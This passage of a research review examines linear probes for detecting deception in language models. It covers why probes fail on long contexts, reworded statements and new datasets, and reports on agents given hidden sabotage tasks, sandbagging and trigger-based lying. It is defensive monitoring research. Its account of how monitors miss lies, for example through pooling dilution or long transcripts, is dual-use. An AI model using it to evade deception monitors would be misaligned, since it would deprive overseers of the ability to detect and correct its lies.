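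Further training can change this arrangement. Probes trained on four of the statement types had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the original Llama 70B model and 0.62 in the chat version. Probes trained on sycophantic lies still detected them in the chat version, so the information was still present.

A probe may also use a direction that has little influence on the model's answers. Ying and colleagues added truth directions to Llama 8B's activations while it answered 1,024 factual questions. Most of the domain-specific directions increased the model's preference for the correct answer over a wrong one, by an average of 0.05 in log-probability. The general direction reduced that preference by 0.07. Both effects are small. The general direction was also defined partly from sycophancy data, so it may be a poor match for factual questions.

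Researchers draw different practical lessons from this mixture. Ying and colleagues recommend training on the most diverse data possible. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) advises organisations to decide which kind of deception worries them and use a probe designed for it. If collapse removed weak directions first, a general probe and a specialised one could fail at different depths.

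Al Zami and colleagues tried to separate two components of lying, playing a deceptive role and knowing the true answer. To find a persona direction, they asked models to play deceptive and honest characters and subtracted the average honest representation from the average deceptive one. To find a knowledge direction, they compared 60 questions the model could answer with 60 that nobody could. They followed every question with the same scripted denial of knowledge, so that the wording of the reply could not distinguish the two groups.

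They then tested both directions on lies and honest denials with the same wording. For comparison, they scored 1,000 random directions and recorded the value that only 2.5% of them exceeded:

| Model | Knowledge direction | Best persona direction | Upper limit for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.793 | 0.721 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.840 | 0.784 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.602 | 0.550 | 0.584 |
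| Gemma 3 27B | 0.585 | 0.624 | 0.622 |

The knowledge direction beat the limit clearly in two models and narrowly in Qwen. It failed in Gemma, where the test had only 34 lies and matched only the opening sentence of the replies. The lies and honest denials were also answers to different questions, so a difference in subject could explain some of the success.

On Llama's five benchmark datasets, the persona direction had an average AUROC of 0.899 and the knowledge direction 0.825. Adding their scores gave 0.906, about the same as the persona direction alone, but raised AUROC on the identically worded replies by 0.066. The two directions therefore seem to contain partly different evidence, which a single number for "deception" does not show.

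If texts varied equally in thousands of directions, a random direction would almost always have an AUROC close to 0.5. On the full dataset that included these denials, the upper limit for random directions in Llama was 0.926. Nearly all the lies in that dataset were denials of knowledge, while most of the honest answers were not, and this difference in wording evidently affected many directions at once. A high AUROC along an arbitrary direction is therefore weak evidence that the direction represents deception.

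### Do lies raise the rank of the token matrix?

The experiments above look for dimensions that separate different texts. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, instead measures the token matrix of each text and reports that lying makes it less compressible, which is the opposite of collapse. The measure is residual rank:

$$RR(X) = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sigma_i}{\sum_i \sigma_i}.$$

This is the share of the sum of the singular values that remains after excluding the eight largest. Nyoma averages it over the layers and interprets a high value as a sign of conflict between the model's knowledge and its output.

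In the first experiment, Nyoma fine-tuned GPT-2, a small, old model, to answer questions correctly unless the prompt contained a trigger word, and wrongly if it did. Nyoma fine-tuned a separate copy, the "naive liar", only on the wrong answers, and uses it to separate lying from being wrong. The table gives the average residual rank on 20 facts held out of training.

| Condition | Trigger in prompt | Answer | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium |
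|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | No | Right | 0.076 | 0.082 |
| Deceptive | Yes | Wrong | 0.165 | 0.178 |
| Naive liar | No | Wrong | 0.077 | 0.078 |

Residual rank was 2.1 to 2.3 times higher for the deceptive answers than for the naive liar's. But only the deceptive prompts contained a trigger, so the trigger could account for the whole difference. The two conditions without it had almost the same residual rank, even though one gave right answers and the other wrong ones. Adding the trigger to the naive liar's prompts would test this.

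In short prompts, a few more tokens can raise the residual rank a lot, even when the text contains no lie. A text with eight tokens or fewer always has a residual rank of zero. If all the token vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the residual rank is 0.20 for ten tokens and 0.38 for 13.

Nyoma also tested chat models without fine-tuning them. Each model answered every question twice, first plainly and then in a role-play where the true answer counted as wrong. The test covered 18 facts for Qwen2.5 1.5B, 40 for Qwen2.5 7B and 34 for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. Residual rank was higher for the lie on every fact, averaging 1.4 times the rank for the plain answer in both Qwen models and 2.6 times in Phi-3-mini.

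Differences between the prompts could explain this consistency. All the lies used the same role-play template and all the honest answers came from short, direct questions, so any effect of the template would appear in every pair. In the smallest model, ordinary mistakes also had a higher residual rank than honest correct answers (0.208 compared with 0.176), so the measure may partly track uncertainty.

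To control for length, Nyoma padded the honest prompts for 20 facts with repetitions of "Note:" until they had as many tokens as the lie prompts. Residual rank for honest answers rose from 0.160 to 0.179, compared with 0.238 for lies. The lie still had the higher residual rank in all 20 pairs, but the gap shrank by about a quarter.

However, repeated tokens are a poor substitute for varied text, even when the token counts match, because their vectors are likely to be similar and add few new directions. For example, a text of 20 perpendicular vectors of equal length has a residual rank of 0.60. Adding ten more perpendicular vectors raises it to 0.73, but adding ten copies of a single new vector lowers it to 0.56. A stricter control would use the same role-play template and the same amount of varied text, but have the character tell the truth.

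A massive activation at the first token makes the measure even more sensitive to sequence length. Suppose the first token's vector has norm 100 and the others have norm 1, all perpendicular. Going from 20 tokens to 30 raises residual rank from 0.10 to 0.17, an increase of 69%. Without the first vector, the increase is only 25%. In the 20-token case, doubling the norms of the other 19 vectors without changing their directions also raises residual rank from 0.10 to 0.17. Nyoma's formula includes every vector and does not rescale them.

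The best evidence for the idea comes from a bluffing game in which the models made up their own lies. Nyoma compared these lies with truthful answers to a prompt of nearly the same length that asked the model to help a teammate. Residual rank was higher for the lie on all 24 facts for Qwen2.5 7B and all 11 for Phi-3-mini. Length can explain little of this result, but the instructions differed and their tokens were part of the matrix. The higher rank may therefore come from the request to deceive rather than from any conflict with the model's knowledge.

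*Rift* also includes ordinary linear probes, trained on 12 facts from each of three subjects. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, a probe trained on lies about geography had an AUROC of at least 0.965 on science at every layer. Boxo and colleagues' deception probes were at chance in early layers, so the success of Nyoma's probe in those layers suggests that it detected the template. In a harder test, probes trained on role-play lies had to detect bluffing lies, and vice versa. Within the same model, their average AUROC was 0.873, which suggests that some of the signal does not depend on the template.

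## Does probe accuracy fall as the context grows?

Probes trained on short texts often fail on long ones, sometimes almost completely. In the best-measured case, changing how the token scores were combined fixed most of the failure, so the model's activations still contained the information needed for detection. But that case concerns requests for help with cyberattacks. The tests of truth and deception probes either use much shorter texts or don't isolate the effect of length.

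The theorems on length describe how the model's own vectors change as attention spreads out over a longer text, and how the vectors for nearly identical texts converge. Long texts cause a separate problem in the probe, which has to combine thousands of token scores into one.

### How pooling fails on long texts

Suppose a probe flags a text as deceptive when the mean of its token scores is above zero. A deceptive passage of 50 tokens scores +4 per token, and every other token scores −1. In a text of 200 tokens, the mean is

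$$\frac{50 \times 4 - 150}{200} = 0.25,$$

so the probe flags the text. In a text of 100,000 tokens, the same passage gives

$$\frac{50 \times 4 - 99{,}950}{100{,}000} = -0.9975,$$

and the probe misses it. The token scores are the same as before, so this failure needs no collapse. With these numbers, the mean drops below zero as soon as the text is longer than 250 tokens.

A lower threshold for long texts would solve part of the problem. An honest text has a mean of −1 at any length, so a deceptive text of $n$ tokens still scores higher by $250/n$. But real token scores vary. If each has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in the mean is $1/\sqrt{n}$, which shrinks more slowly than the gap:

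| Tokens | Mean score of the deceptive text | Flagged at a threshold of 0 | AUROC among texts of this length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.25 | Yes | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | −0.975 | No | 0.96 |
| 100,000 | −0.9975 | No | 0.71 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.99975 | No | 0.57 |

At 10,000 tokens, the probe still ranks texts well and only its threshold is wrong, but at a million tokens its ranking is close to chance.

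Taking the maximum token score instead of the mean avoids this dilution, because the passage still scores +4 however much text surrounds it. The drawback is that every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If an honest token has a one-in-100,000 chance of crossing the threshold and the tokens are independent, the chance of a false alarm in an honest text of 100,000 tokens is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{100{,}000} \approx 0.63.$$

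If a probe flags a text whenever any token scores above a threshold, and each token independently has a one-in-100,000 chance of a false alarm, the false alarm rate is 0.2% for a text of 200 tokens and 63% for a text of 100,000. Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, so the true rate for a long text would be lower. A higher threshold also helps. Reducing the rate from 63% to 1% requires a one-in-ten-million chance per token, and if the scores follow a bell curve, this means raising the threshold by less than one standard deviation.

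A third option is an attention probe, which takes a weighted average with learned weights. It uses softmax, so it can have the same dispersion problem as the model's own attention heads. Suppose the probe's attention scores are 5 higher for the deceptive tokens, which gives each of them about 148 times the weight of an ordinary token. The pooled score is then 3.9 in a text of 200 tokens but −0.65 in one of 100,000. If the difference in attention scores is 10, the pooled score at 100,000 tokens is 3.6. Training only on short texts does little to push the probe toward the larger difference, because the smaller one already works there.

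### Million-token prompts

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested all these rules on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The work informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini. They trained most of the probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short prompts.

To make long test prompts, they surrounded a short request with code from public repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the attacks, the harmful request came before all the code, after all of it or just before the last repository. Every probe read the same middle layer:

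| Probe | Long prompts in training | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | No | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, maximum of a running average | No | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | No | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention | Yes | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Rolling attention | No | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| AlphaEvolve design | No | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% |
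| Sum of 20 maxima | No | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |

The rolling attention probe computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens, then takes the highest average. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, tried about 2,500 probe designs.

These results fit the arithmetic. Averaging over the whole prompt missed nearly all the long attacks, and one of the probes built on maxima wrongly flagged most harmless prompts. Using short windows avoided both problems, because a window inside the harmful request contains no unrelated code to dilute it.

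Kramár and colleagues also combined the results of nine tests into one error figure. It counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so it is not the share of prompts the probe got wrong. The attention probe trained on long prompts scored 2.38%, and the AlphaEvolve design, trained only on short ones, scored 2.53%, but the uncertainty is large enough that this gap means little. The mean-pooled linear probe scored only 6.18% despite missing almost every long attack.

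Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the activations do not fit in the training chips' memory. If each activation vector has 4,096 coordinates stored at two bytes each, one layer's vectors for a million tokens take up about 8 gigabytes. Redesigning the probe avoids the extra cost.

### What the recovery shows about collapse

Probes could detect the attacks even in prompts close to a million tokens long, so the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept enough information to distinguish the harmful request from the surrounding code. If over-mixing had erased that difference, no pooling rule could have found the request.

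The first two rows of the table are the best evidence about linear probes. Kramár and colleagues trained both probes with mean pooling and changed the pooling rule only for testing. The new rule cut the share of long attacks missed from 99.1% to 1.7%. False alarms rose, but many individual token scores evidently still separated attacks from code. The successful attention probes are weaker evidence about linear probes because they pass each token's vector through a small nonlinear network before pooling.

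Some of the attacks don't test over-mixing. The causal mask gives a request at the start of the prompt the same vectors it would have in a short prompt, so attention could make a request less distinct only if the request follows a large amount of code. The published miss rates combine all three request positions. If each position accounts for about a third of the attacks, an overall miss rate of 1.3% means a miss rate of at most about 4% at any one position.

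A harmful request may also be easier to detect than a lie. Its wording often reveals it, and residual connections carry information about each word through the layers at that word's own tokens. A lie can be worded exactly like an honest statement, and the evidence that it is false may be in a document hundreds of thousands of tokens earlier. Attention then has to bring that information to the lie's tokens before a probe there can detect it. The Gemini results don't show how well attention does this over such distances.

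### Which tokens to combine

The pooling rule that best finds a short request in a long stretch of code may do poorly when the evidence is spread throughout the text. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) compared six pooling rules on Llama 3.3 70B, using probes trained to recognise conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. Attention pooling, mean pooling and an average that gives more weight to high-scoring tokens worked best. Probes on the last token did consistently poorly. Rules based on a maximum came close to the best only on a set of medical dialogues.

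McKenzie and colleagues suggest that recognising high stakes often depends on the whole conversation, while in the medical dialogues a few specific words may be enough. If they are right, longer texts can help a mean-pooled probe. Suppose each token in a high-stakes text scores 0.1 higher on average than one in an ordinary text, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. A single token's score then gives an AUROC of 0.53, and the mean score of 1,000 tokens gives 0.99. The maximum score of those tokens gives less than 0.6.

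*The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (ICML 2026) also found that averaging the vectors of the tokens a model generated gave a representation that matched independent reference data better than any single token's vector. Averaging the vectors of the prompt tokens had no such benefit. Despite its title, the paper measured how well representations capture meaning and did not test truth probes.

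Pooling also affects how a probe responds to the format of an answer. In a small 2026 experiment on Llama 3.2 3B, probes trained on role-played deception were tested on sandbagging. The experimenter replaced each sandbagging response with a fixed sentence giving the same answer. This raised AUROC from 0.22 to 0.43 with mean pooling over the whole response, but lowered it from 0.58 to 0.39 with mean pooling over the last four tokens. Of these four scores, only 0.58 was better than chance.

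*AgentDecept* (2026), a deception benchmark for AI agents working under pressure, also uses the maximum rule. It trains separate linear probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation, and takes each probe's highest score on any token the agent wrote during a task. This suits an agent that lies once in a long task, but the chance of a false alarm grows as the agent writes more.

### When the lie comes early

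A last-token probe uses a single score, so averaging cannot dilute its signal, but it depends on the model's attention to carry evidence of the lie to the end of the text. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that attention can fail to do this even in short conversations.

One study turned 5,202 true and false statements into conversations in which an assistant tells the truth or lies. Some conversations ended with the statement, and others continued with a little unrelated small talk. In both Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B, linear probes trained on the bare statements worked well on conversations that ended with the lie but very poorly when small talk followed it. Probes trained on the conversations that ended with the statement failed in the same way.

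The small talk added far too little text for the theorems about very long contexts to explain the failure, and adding more text fixed most of it. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens ended every training and test conversation by asking the model, in a fixed phrase, to consider whether the conversation contained a lie. Probes trained on short conversations then worked much better on the longer ones, but lost a little accuracy among the short formats.

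A control phrase with an instruction to count letters helped less, but was still better than no phrase, so part of the benefit comes from ending every text the same way. The rest probably comes from the question, which causes the model to attend to the lie again. The question came after the small talk, so information about the lie must still have been available at earlier tokens.

One of Ichmoukhamedov and Martens's plots looks like collapse. It shows the two directions in which the short conversations varied most, and the longer ones varied so little along them that Ichmoukhamedov and Martens had to enlarge that part of the plot. But they had subtracted the average vector for each format and topic, so uniform shrinkage cannot explain the errors. Either the difference between true and false shrank more than other differences, or it moved to another direction. With the closing phrase, the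 short and longer conversations had similar spreads.

Subtracting the averages also makes the test easier than real use. Someone monitoring a single conversation wouldn't know the average vector for its format, so they would have to estimate it or set the threshold another way.

### Added context can widen the separation

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) found in *How Context Shapes Truth* that more text can also make true and false answers easier to tell apart in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They told each model to support or to refute each statement, with and without a relevant passage. They took the vector at the last token of the prompt for the true answer and subtracted the corresponding vector for the false answer. They then divided the squared length of this difference with the passage by its squared length without the passage.

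A ratio above 1 means the passage moved the true and false answers further apart. The average ratio in the final layer was above 1 in 22 of the 32 combinations of model and dataset, 1.00 in four and below 1 in six. It ranged from 0.85 to 1.34. Because the ratio uses squared lengths, these extremes correspond to differences about 8% shorter and 16% longer. The ratio usually peaked in the middle layers, where it was almost always above 1.

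Adarsh and colleagues also replaced the relevant passages with random text containing the same number of words. The results for Llama 3.1 8B suggest that length was not the main influence:

| Type of passage | Average length in words | Ratio, relevant passage | Ratio, random characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that agree with what the model knows | 51 | 1.34 | 0.74 |
| Geographical fact checks | 154 | 1.18 | 0.96 |
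| Film synopses | 458 | 1.13 | 1.01 |
| Company descriptions | 658 | 1.15 | 1.08 |

Random characters brought true and false answers closer together in the dataset with the shortest passages and moved them slightly farther apart in the one with the longest. If extra text simply diluted the signal, the opposite should happen. The four other datasets fit the trend closely, and Mistral's 12-billion-parameter model shows it roughly, but the two smaller models do not. The datasets contain different statements, so the trend can't confidently be attributed to length. 658 words is also very short compared with current context windows.

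Adarsh and colleagues did not measure how much the texts varied for other reasons, so the wider separation may not make a probe more accurate. Their prompts also told the model which answer to give, so the difference between the vectors may partly reflect the instruction.

Adding context also changed the direction of the difference. The directions with and without context were nearly perpendicular in the early layers and more alike in the middle layers, but never identical. In three of the four models, they moved apart again in later layers when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training. A probe trained without context can therefore lose accuracy even while the separation grows. In some conversations, the truth direction reverses.

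### Deception in long agent transcripts

AI agents produce some of the longest texts that a deception probe might have to monitor. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts and tested them on agents told to pursue a hidden task alongside their assigned one.

Their method resembles the closing phrase. After each of the agent's actions, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and the answer "No." They then subtracted the score for "Yes" from the score for "No." The probes used only the tokens of this last exchange, so there was no pooling over a long transcript. Evidence from earlier actions could affect the score only through the model's attention.

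In SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated workplaces for testing sabotage, the three largest agents averaged about 34 steps per task. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 in SHADE-Arena and 0.980 in BashArena, a similar test in which agents work at a command line. The best monitors that read only the agents' actions scored 0.977 and 0.976. The probes may have partly detected the instruction to pursue the hidden task, but steps taken before the agent started on that task counted as innocent, which limits how much detecting the instruction could have raised the probes' scores.

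These best probes were nonlinear. On most of the larger models in SHADE-Arena, the average of linear probes from six layers scored within 0.05 of them. The exception was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, where the linear probes scored 0.89 and the two most complex designs scored 0.98. The gap was larger in BashArena, where the linear probes scored 0.73 to 0.85 on Kimi K3, depending on the question, and the complex designs scored 0.97 to 0.99. The last exchange clearly still contained the evidence, but the linear probes used only one of its tokens and extracted less of it.

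Kimi K3 is also the only one of these models that always keeps its earlier reasoning in the context, which makes its transcripts longer. To check whether this explained the gap between complex and linear probes, Hollinsworth and colleagues kept the earlier reasoning in the context for Nvidia's Nemotron-3 models too. The complex probes gained no advantage over the linear ones there, so the extra reasoning probably does not explain the gap on Kimi K3.

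The same comparison is close to a direct test of length, because the context grew while the agents' actions and the labels stayed the same. Keeping the agents' reasoning in the context lowered every probe's AUROC by 0.13 to 0.17 on the smallest Nemotron-3 model, leaving it between 0.47 and 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. AUROC fell by 0.03 to 0.08 on the middle model and changed by less than 0.02 on the largest. Because the added text was the agents' reasoning, its content may have mattered as much as its length.

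The long episodes in BashArena also produced more false positives. Hollinsworth and colleagues reduced them by asking a more specific question, "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?" On Kimi K3, this raised the linear probes' AUROC by 0.12. Like the closing phrase, the question changed how well a probe worked without shortening the transcript.

These results combine transcripts of different lengths, and there appears to be no published test of a deception probe at set lengths above 100,000 tokens. Martin and Roger ran such a test on language models that read transcripts as text in *Classifier Context Rot* (2026), and found that leading models missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity. Researchers could test deception probes the same way, by placing harmless activity before a known lie without changing the lie.

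## When a probe fails, how can collapse be told from other causes?

If the vectors for different texts collapse onto one another, a probe should rank true and false statements no better than chance, and training a new probe on the same vectors should not help. In many reported failures, however, either the probe ranks statements in the wrong order or a new probe at the same layer works well.

### When true and false change places

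In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a clear case of reversal in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions about basic science, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and about the model's identity. They paired each question with both "Yes" and "No", then trained a logistic regression on the answer token's vector to separate factual answers from non-factual ones.

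Lampinen and colleagues first trained a probe only on questions with no conversation before them. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two examples of wrong answers. On new questions, the probe scored non-factual answers higher than factual ones. It may have learned which answer the model was expected to give, which is normally the factual one. They therefore added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data, with answers still labelled by whether they were factual. The expected answer in these versions is wrong, so a probe can't rely on expectation alone.

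They measured how well the improved probe separated the answers with a margin,

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[s(q_i, a_i^+) - s(q_i, a_i^-)\right],$$

where $s$ is the probe's score, $a_i^+$ is the factual answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^-$ is the non-factual one. If the factual answer scores 3 and the other −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the two scores change places, it adds −5. If both answers score 0.5, it adds nothing.

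Lampinen and colleagues then replayed two conversations to the model as if it had taken part in them. One was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. In both cases, the margin for general questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions about the conversation's own topic became negative. The model's answers changed in a similar way:

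| Questions | Model's accuracy with no conversation | After the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts, consciousness conversation | 99% | 95% |
| Consciousness of the model | 86% | 36% |
| General facts, chakra conversation | 99% | 95% |
| Chakras | 78% | 0% |

Collapse is a poor explanation for this. Both groups of questions followed the same conversation and passed through the same layers, so a general loss of information with length or depth should have affected both. Length alone had little effect, since the margins barely moved after a long science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. In a scripted debate between two copies of a model, the margin shifted back and forth with the side the model was playing. In the chakra conversation, adding an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies moved the margin part of the way back, despite lengthening the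 context. Lampinen and colleagues think the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing.

There is also a geometric reason. Let $\delta$ be the average difference between the vectors for factual and non-factual answers, and $\theta$ the angle between $\delta$ and the probe's weights $w$. The average margin per question is

$$\lVert w \rVert \, \lVert \delta \rVert \cos\theta.$$

Collapse shortens $\delta$, which can bring the margin close to zero but can't make it negative. A negative margin requires an angle of more than 90 degrees.

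A margin near zero doesn't prove collapse. Turning $\delta$ 60 degrees away from the probe's weights halves the margin, just as halving $\delta$'s length would, and turning it 90 degrees reduces the margin to zero. Researchers therefore have to measure length and angle separately, as Adarsh and colleagues did when they added passages to statements. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, passages that contradicted the model's knowledge turned the truth direction 22 degrees further, on average, than random characters with the same number of words, so the content of the added text mattered, not just the amount.

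### Probes that measured something else

A probe can also reverse because it never measured truth. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally but give a rival the opposite value. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer always match, so a probe trained only on those conversations could learn either one. The two are always opposite in conversations with rivals, so an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth is the same result as an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

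Jayabahu found these values in a version of Gemma 2 9B that was trained with rewards to play the game and lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, the probe trained on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same vectors.

When a single probe fails in deeper layers, it can easily look as if those layers have collapsed and lost the information, even when they still hold it. The ally-trained probe was perfect in some earlier layers, then began to fail around the middle of the network. But the probe trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 by layer 4 and stayed there to the end.

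This comparison is limited because the second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled conversations with rivals. The prompt also states the secret bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of the input rather than something the model worked out. In a harder version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation was then at chance through layer 16 of Gemma 2 9B but reached 1.000 deeper in the network, so the bit became easier for a linear probe to read with depth.

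Surface features of a sentence can cause a similar reversal. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In Llama 3.1 8B, probes from layer 4 onward were almost perfect on affirmative statements, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to zero. By the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked on both.

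To explain this, they compared a direction that separates true from false in all statements with one that reverses when a statement contains "not". At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about a third, and after that the general direction accounted for more. Transfer to negated statements therefore improved with depth, whereas collapse would make it worsen.

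The choice of token can decide whether a probe works. Von Klinski and colleagues took a truth probe that read the last token of a statement and scored 0.628 on one set of lies the model told while role-playing. Reading the token that ends the assistant's turn instead raised the score to 0.900. But both versions scored far below chance, at 0.070 and 0.164, on a test designed to detect probes that confuse lying with compliance.

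### Failures on new datasets

An average can be misleading, as a 2026 test on five small Llama and Gemma models shows. The test used Apollo Research's datasets of role-played deception, insider trading and sandbagging. The probes had a mean AUROC of about 0.9 on new examples from their training dataset, but 0.468 over 30 tests on a different dataset.

The individual scores do not look like the result of collapse, although that mean does. Probes trained on role-play scored between 0.157 and 0.273 on sandbagging in all five models. The other 25 tests must have averaged about 0.52. The model and layer also stayed the same between training and testing, and probes trained on sandbagging itself scored at least 0.99, so some difference between the classes was easy to read, though it may not have been deception. Sandbagging responses are answers to multiple-choice questions, while role-play responses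 are free text, and probes scored almost perfectly even on the 1-billion-parameter model.

In a larger study, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested probes on ten deception datasets with Gemma 2 9B, always at layer 20:

| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trained with a general instruction to be honest or deceptive | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate validation data | 0.721 |
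| Best probe for each dataset, from 16 types of deception | 0.797 |

New probes, each trained on one dataset and tested on held-out examples from it, reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Layer 20 therefore contained enough information to separate the classes, but the original probes did not use it. As in the smaller test, the new probes could have learned features specific to each dataset.

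The largest gain came on a part of the MASK benchmark, where models face pressure to lie about facts they know. AUROC rose from 0.374 with the general probe to 0.697 with one trained on lying under pressure. In one example, a prompt cast the model as a Boeing spokesperson and asked an awkward question about the 737 MAX, and the general probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that this probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie, which resembles the confusion in Jayabahu's game.

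They also trained about 2,000 probes with different instructions, training facts, tokens and layers. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the choice of layer only 2.7%. But they tried only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42, so the 2.7% doesn't measure the effect of using the first or last layers.

### Failures that survive retraining

The evidence most compatible with collapse comes from tests that change the wording of statements. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained over 2,000 probes on ten models from four families. They altered true and false statements by adding typos and stray punctuation, negating them, translating them into French and Spanish, or rearranging them to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*.

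Unlike the studies above, this study trained and tested each probe on altered statements. On a set of simple facts, Llama 3.1 8B's probes began with an AUROC of at least 0.96, which fell as the wording became less familiar to the model. Linear and nonlinear probes declined at nearly the same rate, with slopes of −0.43 and −0.46. A rotated direction would not explain the decline, because probes trained on the altered statements could have found it.

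Negation was an exception, since it had no effect on the nonlinear probe once it had been trained on negated statements. This fits the results of Poulis and colleagues, where the problem also lay in the probe's training data. Translation, by contrast, lowered AUROC considerably even after retraining.

By a collapse of truth representations, Haller and colleagues mean only that true and false statements became harder to separate. They did not vary depth or context length, and the theory of over-mixing gives no reason to expect a typo to make the representations of different texts converge. The model may instead have failed to recognise the fact, since its accuracy at judging statements true or false, measured from its next-token probabilities, also fell as the wording became less familiar.

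*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) provides some evidence from small language models that a probe can fail because the model hasn't learned the relevant facts. True and false statements were easier to separate on a dataset where the model had often learned the fact (AUROC 0.795) than on the more ambiguous TruthfulQA (0.656), and the two classes overlapped where it had not. If a model has no information about which statements are true, its vectors can't separate them by truth, however distinct they are in other ways.

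To check whether knowledge made a difference, Haller and colleagues kept only the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly. Probe accuracy still fell at a similar rate. But the model had answered the questions in their original form, so it may still have failed to recognise the same facts in the altered wording.

### How much can better training data recover?

The probes may have failed because their training data wasn't varied enough. Ying and colleagues tested this with statements that came after an instruction to pretend to be dishonest. They count a true statement as the lie here because it breaks the instruction. A probe trained on these examples had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements, but one trained on all their datasets together did well on both kinds of statement. The same approach recovered most of the performance lost to unfamiliar writing styles in Gemma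 3. Von Klinski and colleagues also got their most robust probe by expanding the training data to include questions with forced opposite answers.

A narrower probe can also work if its users know what kind of deception to expect. Natarajan and colleagues' matched probes averaged 0.797, but this figure is optimistic because they chose the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. In a fairer test, they generated examples of 16 types of deception. For 12 of the types, the probe designed for that type beat the general one.

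These gains show that the information was still there in the cases where better training fixed the probe. A probe may still miss a kind of lie that was absent from its training data, and someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying may have no labelled examples to add.

### What each cause predicts

The table shows what should happen to a probe that worked in its original setting but fails in a new one. The margin is the old probe's average score for one class minus its average for the other. The spread is how much scores vary within a class.

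| Cause | Margin | Spread within a class | Retrained linear probe | Retrained nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse across texts | Falls toward zero | Falls less than the margin | Fails | Fails if noise or rounding hides the difference |
| Reversed direction | Becomes negative | Little change | Works | Works |
| Rotated direction | Falls, to zero at 90 degrees | Little change | Works | Works |
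| Dilution by pooling | Falls as the text grows | Falls less than the margin | Works if the pooling rule changes | Works if the pooling rule changes |
| Surface cues | Depends on whether the cue still matches the label | Often grows | Works if training data separate the cue from the label | Works if training data separate the cue from the label |
| Shifted threshold | No change | No change | Works | Works |
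| Signal no longer linear | Near zero | Little change | Fails | Works |
| Fact unknown to the model | Near zero | Little change | Fails | Fails |

The spread matters in the first row because AUROC doesn't change if the margin and the spread shrink by the same factor. Surface cues can widen the spread because the probe scores texts with the cue differently from texts without it, and each class now contains both. Changing the probe's offset is enough to correct a shifted threshold.

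Dilution, unlike collapse, leaves the scores of individual tokens intact, so a new way of pooling those scores can recover the signal, as Kramár and colleagues found. One can distinguish collapse from missing knowledge by asking the model the question in the same wording and checking whether the vectors of different texts have moved closer together.

Plots are a less reliable test for collapse. Long and colleagues plotted Llama 3.1 8B's vectors along the two directions in which they varied most. True and false statements about cities formed separate groups, but those on mixed subjects overlapped, as if they had collapsed. Linear probes could still separate many of the true statements from the false ones, using directions that the plot left out.

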